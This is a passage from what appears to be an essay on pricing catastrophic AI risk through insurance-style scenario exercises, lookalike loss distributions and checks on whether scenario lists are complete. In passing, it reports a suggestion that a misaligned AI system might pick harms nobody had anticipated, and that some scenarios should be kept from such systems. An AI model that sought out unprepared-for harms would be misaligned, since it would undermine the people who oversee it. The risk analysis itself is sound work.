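where r is the number of the round. With π_1 = 0.2, π_max = 0.8 and ψ = 0.3, the analyst in the example misses $592 million a year in the first round, about $280 million in the fifth and about $180 million in the tenth. The gap never falls below $148 million, because π stops at 0.8.

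Formal scenario writing therefore helps most in the early rounds, and when the analyst's awareness of the imagined risks starts low, grows slowly or has a low maximum. Without it, awareness grows through casual speculation rather than a longer loss record, so the analyst is no longer relying on history alone. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that even a moderate π is too optimistic where no institution writes scenarios regularly.

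### Running the exercise for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run a yearly exercise for AI catastrophes like the Treasury's for terrorism. They argue that insurers have the staff, computing power and financial motive to estimate losses well, and that existing war games about AI rarely produce a figure for the damage. Only the government can make nearly all insurers take part. An estimated 700 or more took part in the Treasury's exercise in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the scenario exercises that the insurance market Lloyd's ran in 2023. The Treasury's terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

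They discuss the objection that the terrorism scenarios are too narrow to serve as a model. A bomb in Atlanta damages one city, but an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others. They reply that much of the damage would be of kinds insurers already estimate, whether or not AI was involved. They add that nobody can know how well the exercise works for AI without trying it, and that terrorism insurance also looked hopeless in 2001.

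The reply is convincing for damage to buildings and for lost business, but less so for cascades. In the Ashburn scenario, the Treasury decided how far the damage spread and how quickly the cloud provider recovered, and insurers only had to work out which policies would pay. For an AI catastrophe, the spread and the recovery time are the hardest to estimate, and insurers have no special knowledge of either. The proposal also mentions the $240 billion nuclear loss when describing insurers' role in the exercise. The Treasury produced that figure with commercial models, so it isn't evidence that insurers can price a disaster of that size.

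Another objection is that official disaster stories would spread alarm and lead governments to hold back useful technology. *Dark Speculation* shows that one wildly overestimated scenario could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a system, especially in the early rounds. Carpenter and colleagues reply that underwriting would calm such fears, because experts would give the least plausible stories little weight. But the experts would have to estimate probabilities to do this, which the Treasury doesn't ask for. A version for AI would have to add this step, for which insurers have the least data.

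Carpenter and colleagues also rely on underwriters being independent of the people who write the scenarios. In their model, underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined catastrophe gets larger. They give no evidence for this, and the estimates for wars suggest the opposite, since analysts disagreed most about the largest wars.

Their strongest defence of the exercise is that a detailed story can reveal a point at which someone could have stepped in. A government can act on that without knowing whether the event would come once in 100 years or once in 10,000. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A government reading this could decide to monitor requests to such systems and watch the laboratories that hold the necessary materials. This is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't help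 anyone estimate the largest loss.

### Borrowing a distribution

Instead of pricing separate scenarios, an analyst can borrow a whole loss distribution from a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, the analyst might start with the known delays of ordinary robots and then allow for a small chance ε of a much worse kind of failure:

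F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × F_0(x) + ε × F_Z(x)

Here F_0(x) is the probability that an ordinary robot's delay is at most x. F_Z(x) is the same probability for the new kind of failure, whose delays follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as a generalized Pareto with a positive ξ. Only F_0 comes from data on the older technology. The analyst chooses ε and the shape of the new tail by expert judgement, then revises them as AI failures accumulate. Perrier also describes a simpler version that starts with the old distribution unchanged and refits it to the new data.

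The probability of the worst outcomes depends mostly on the judgement about the tail. Suppose 2% of failures are of the new kind (ε = 2%) and their sizes follow a power law above some size u. If the tail exponent α is 1.5, about 1 failure in 1.6 million exceeds 1,000u. If α is 1, the chance rises to 1 in 50,000. Halving ε only halves these chances. New data will let us correct the borrowed part of the curve long before the tail, because 1,000 failures would include only about 20 of the new kind. By the rule used earlier for cyber events, an α of 1.5 estimated from 20 events has a standard error of about 0.34.

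Perrier tried the method on an invented supply chain with three stages, which were forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. Replacing all three stages with AI cut the chance of total losses above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second version, which linked failures across the stages differently, AI also made large total losses more common. Perrier presents these results as hypothetical. Because Perrier assumed a heavier tail for AI, the simulations illustrate the effects of such a tail but are not evidence that AI has one.

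### Completeness in place of stationarity

Carpenter and colleagues reject the idea that future harm must resemble past harm, and they expect that the worst losses could keep growing. In their model, total risk can change as new kinds of catastrophe begin, but each kind is stationary once it starts, with a constant frequency. Underwriters would therefore have to reprice old scenarios whenever AI systems became more capable or defences improved. The Treasury's exercise doesn't do this because it uses a new scenario each year (Federal Register, 2026). Pricing the Ashburn attack again in 2027 would show how the estimated loss had changed.

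The larger assumption is that the list of scenarios is complete enough. Suppose the three imagined events in the invented example are the only ones that can cost $15 billion or more. The grid collapse has a 4.9% chance of happening within fifty years, so the smallest loss with at most a 5% chance of being exceeded is $40 billion. If underwriters estimate that the collapse happens once in 900 years instead of once in 1,000, its chance rises to 5.4% and that loss jumps to $240 billion. If the list omits a still larger event that happens once in 500 years, $240 billion has more than a 9% chance of being exceeded.

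Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have written a long list of scenarios may underestimate what remains unimagined. Writers tend to repeat familiar stories or prefer dramatic ones. A misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action because nobody had described it and prepared for it, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems. They would keep writing scenarios until the expected benefit of another round no longer justified the effort, but that benefit depends on how bad the next unimagined event is likely to be.

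They recommend using diverse teams of writers, which would also allow a rough check on completeness. Suppose two teams each write 40 scenarios without consulting each other, and 20 appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's scenarios, which suggests that it has found about half of all scenarios. The total would then be about 80, of which the two teams together have found 60. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. But the calculation does not estimate how large the missing 20 events would be, and it works only if the teams think independently. Two teams that had read the same reports and novels would share more scenarios, so the estimate of what both had missed would be too low.
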